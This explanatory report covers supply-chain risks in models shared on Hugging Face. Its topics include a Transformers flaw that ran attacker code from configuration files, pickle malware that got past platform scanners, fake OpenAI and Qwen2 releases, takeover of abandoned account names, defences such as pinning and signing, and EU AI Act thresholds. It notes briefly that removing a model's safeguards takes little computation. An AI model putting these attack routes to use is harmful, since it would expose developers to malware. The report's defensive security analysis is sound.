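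A developer who leaves trust_remote_code off can still be exposed to a flaw in the loading software. On 4 June, Pluto Security disclosed such a flaw in Transformers, CVE-2026-4372. An attacker could put malicious content in a model's configuration file, and the ordinary command for loading the model would run the attacker's code even with the setting off (SiliconANGLE, *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code*, 2026). Hugging Face had recommended turning the setting off as the way to examine an untrusted model safely.

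The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x of the Transformers library, according to SecurityBrief Asia's *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (2026). Saving the weights as safetensors would not have helped, because the problem was in a different file. Users had to update the library, and teams that keep old versions for reproducibility are the least likely to do that promptly.

### How common pickle still is

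In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle files in 929 (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM. The most popular of these repositories had 7.2 million downloads a month. A pickle file from a well-known company is unlikely to be malicious, but it gives users a reason to keep software that loads pickle.

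Laufer and colleagues found that only 6.6% of models released with weights used safetensors. Their figure covers the whole hub up to 2025, including old and unpopular models, so it is consistent with the low share of pickle among popular new ones. It is still surprisingly low for a format that became Hugging Face's default in 2023, though the metadata may have missed some files.

PyTorch's restricted loading is a compromise for people who still need pickle. It permits only functions on an approved list, so it also rejects some harmless models. *PickleBall* (2025) reports that 219 of 1,426 repositories with pickled models, about 15%, contained something this loader rejects. PickleBall's more flexible loader failed on 51 of 252 harmless models, according to Qin and colleagues. A user who needs one of those models may turn the protection off.

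### What scanners miss and wrongly flag

Hugging Face scans uploads and shows the results on the model's page. Of the 9,544 pickle files in Qin and colleagues' sample, the platform had marked 5,840 as safe, 2,998 for caution and 21 as unsafe, and had no valid result for the other 685. Warnings on about a third of the scanned files are hard for users to act on.

The researchers then tested PickleScan, the program that Hugging Face uses, on the 685 files that Hugging Face had failed to scan and the 21 it had marked unsafe. They considered all 706 harmless, but PickleScan flagged 177 of them, or 25.1%. These files are not a typical sample, so the rate on ordinary uploads may be different.

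Lan and colleagues, who work at eBay, compared three other scanners on artificial pickle and PyTorch files. The files came in 135 groups, 70 of them malicious and 65 harmless:

| Scanner | Groups with a verdict | Malicious groups flagged | Harmless groups flagged | Typical time per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelAudit | 135 | 70 | 60 | 0.96 s |
| Fickling | 110 | 60 | 50 | 0.06 s |
| ModelScan | 67 | 22 | 0 | 14.3 s |

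ModelScan's verdicts were all correct, but it returned one for only half the groups. A company that treated "no verdict" as "safe" would have let through 48 malicious groups. ModelAudit missed no malicious groups, but it flagged nearly every group. Flagging a file whenever any of the three tools did gave the same result as using ModelAudit alone. Some of the false alarms are defensible, because the harmless files contained unusual constructions that an attacker could also use.

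Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, traces a file's pickle instructions without running them and checks what each function is for. It caught all 92 malicious models in their tests and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. On 9,544 harmless files, that rate would produce about 67 false alarms, compared with roughly 2,400 at PickleScan's rate. But the researchers built both the scanner and the test collection, and attackers have not had time to adapt.

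Real attacks also get past scanners. In March 2026, a fake Qwen2 model stayed on Hugging Face for three days and was downloaded 108 times. It was a pickle file of about 10 kilobytes that gave an attacker remote control of the victim's machine. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that when the file was discovered, every scanner on the platform either showed no issue or had not finished.

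Counts of malicious models can also be too high. JFrog flagged about 100 in 2024 but said that other security researchers might have uploaded some of them (*Some Models Pose Security Risk*). Some abuse of the hub does not threaten people who download models. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes criminals who used the hub to distribute malware for a separate attack and to store the data they stole.

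### Impersonation and abandoned names

Many of these attacks depend on a familiar name. In May 2026, Hugging Face removed a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied its model card almost word for word. The repository contained a script that installed password-stealing malware on Windows computers. It had about 244,000 recorded downloads (CSO Online, *Malicious Hugging Face model masquerading as OpenAI release hits 244K downloads*, 2026). HiddenLayer, which investigated the repository, cautioned that this count might be artificially inflated and that most of the 667 accounts that had liked it appeared to be automatically generated (Claw Times). Because attackers can fake both downloads and likes, these counts are poor evidence that a model is genuine.

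If the owner of an account such as "google-bert" deletes it and the name becomes available, an attacker can register the name and upload a different model at the old address. Every program that still uses the address will then load the new file.

In September 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that Google's and Microsoft's cloud catalogues both offered models whose original owners had deleted their Hugging Face accounts. The researchers registered some of the deleted account names, uploaded models with harmless test code, and gained limited access to the cloud machines that ran them. Google then began checking its catalogue daily for such models. There was no evidence that criminals had done the same as the researchers.

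### Pinned versions, signatures and provenance

Pinning protects against changes made after a developer has checked a model. Each version of a repository has an identifier that depends on its contents, which the developer can put in the loading command. If the owner later changes the files, the program still loads the old version. If a stranger takes over the name, the old version won't exist in the new repository and the download will fail. Someone who pinned a Mir2k model before 26 November would have kept the earlier template, though the file would still have contained the hidden program. Pinning takes almost no effort, but there is little evidence on how many developers do it.

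Publishers can also sign their model files digitally. If OpenAI signed its models and users checked the signatures, they could detect a fake OpenAI release or a genuine one that someone had altered. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models, and Nvidia has begun signing the models in its own catalogue. Taylor Schorlemmer and colleagues compared four software platforms in 2024 and found few signatures on Hugging Face but nearly universal signing on Maven Central, a Java software site that requires signatures. Signing will probably remain uncommon on Hugging Face unless the platform requires it or makes it automatic.

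A signature can't show that the signer is honest or that the model is good. To judge these things, users need provenance records, which describe the base model, the training data and the steps that produced the weights. On Hugging Face, uploaders mostly write these records themselves, so a dishonest uploader can falsely claim that a file was derived from a respected base model.

A developer who needs a standard classifier is safest using a pinned safetensors file from the original publisher, with custom code turned off and the library up to date. This would have stopped most of the attacks described here, but it does not protect against backdoors in the weights. It is also less practical for people who want new or heavily modified models, which often come from unknown accounts.

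### Who answers for a modified model

Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose AI model must document it and meet other duties. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on when someone who modifies such a model also becomes a provider. As a rule, they do only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Even then, their duties as a provider cover only the modification.

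Ordinary fine-tuning comes nowhere near this limit. A common estimate of training computation is six operations for each weight and token. Suppose the original model has 8 billion weights and trained on 15 trillion tokens, and a developer fine-tunes all of it on 100 million:

| | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| One third of that | | 2.4 × 10²³ |
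| Fine-tuning | 6 × 8 billion × 100 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ |

The developer would need 50,000 times as much computation to become a provider. BERT falls outside these rules altogether because BERT-Large took an estimated 2.7 × 10²⁰ operations to train, below the 10²³ that the guidelines use as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

The limit spares small developers a lot of paperwork, but computation is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. Removing a model's refusals takes very little computation. A model can therefore be modified many times, and lose its safeguards, without anyone after the original developer becoming a provider. A company that builds the modified model into a product can still have separate duties, for example if it uses the model to rank job applicants. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the law and do not bind the courts.
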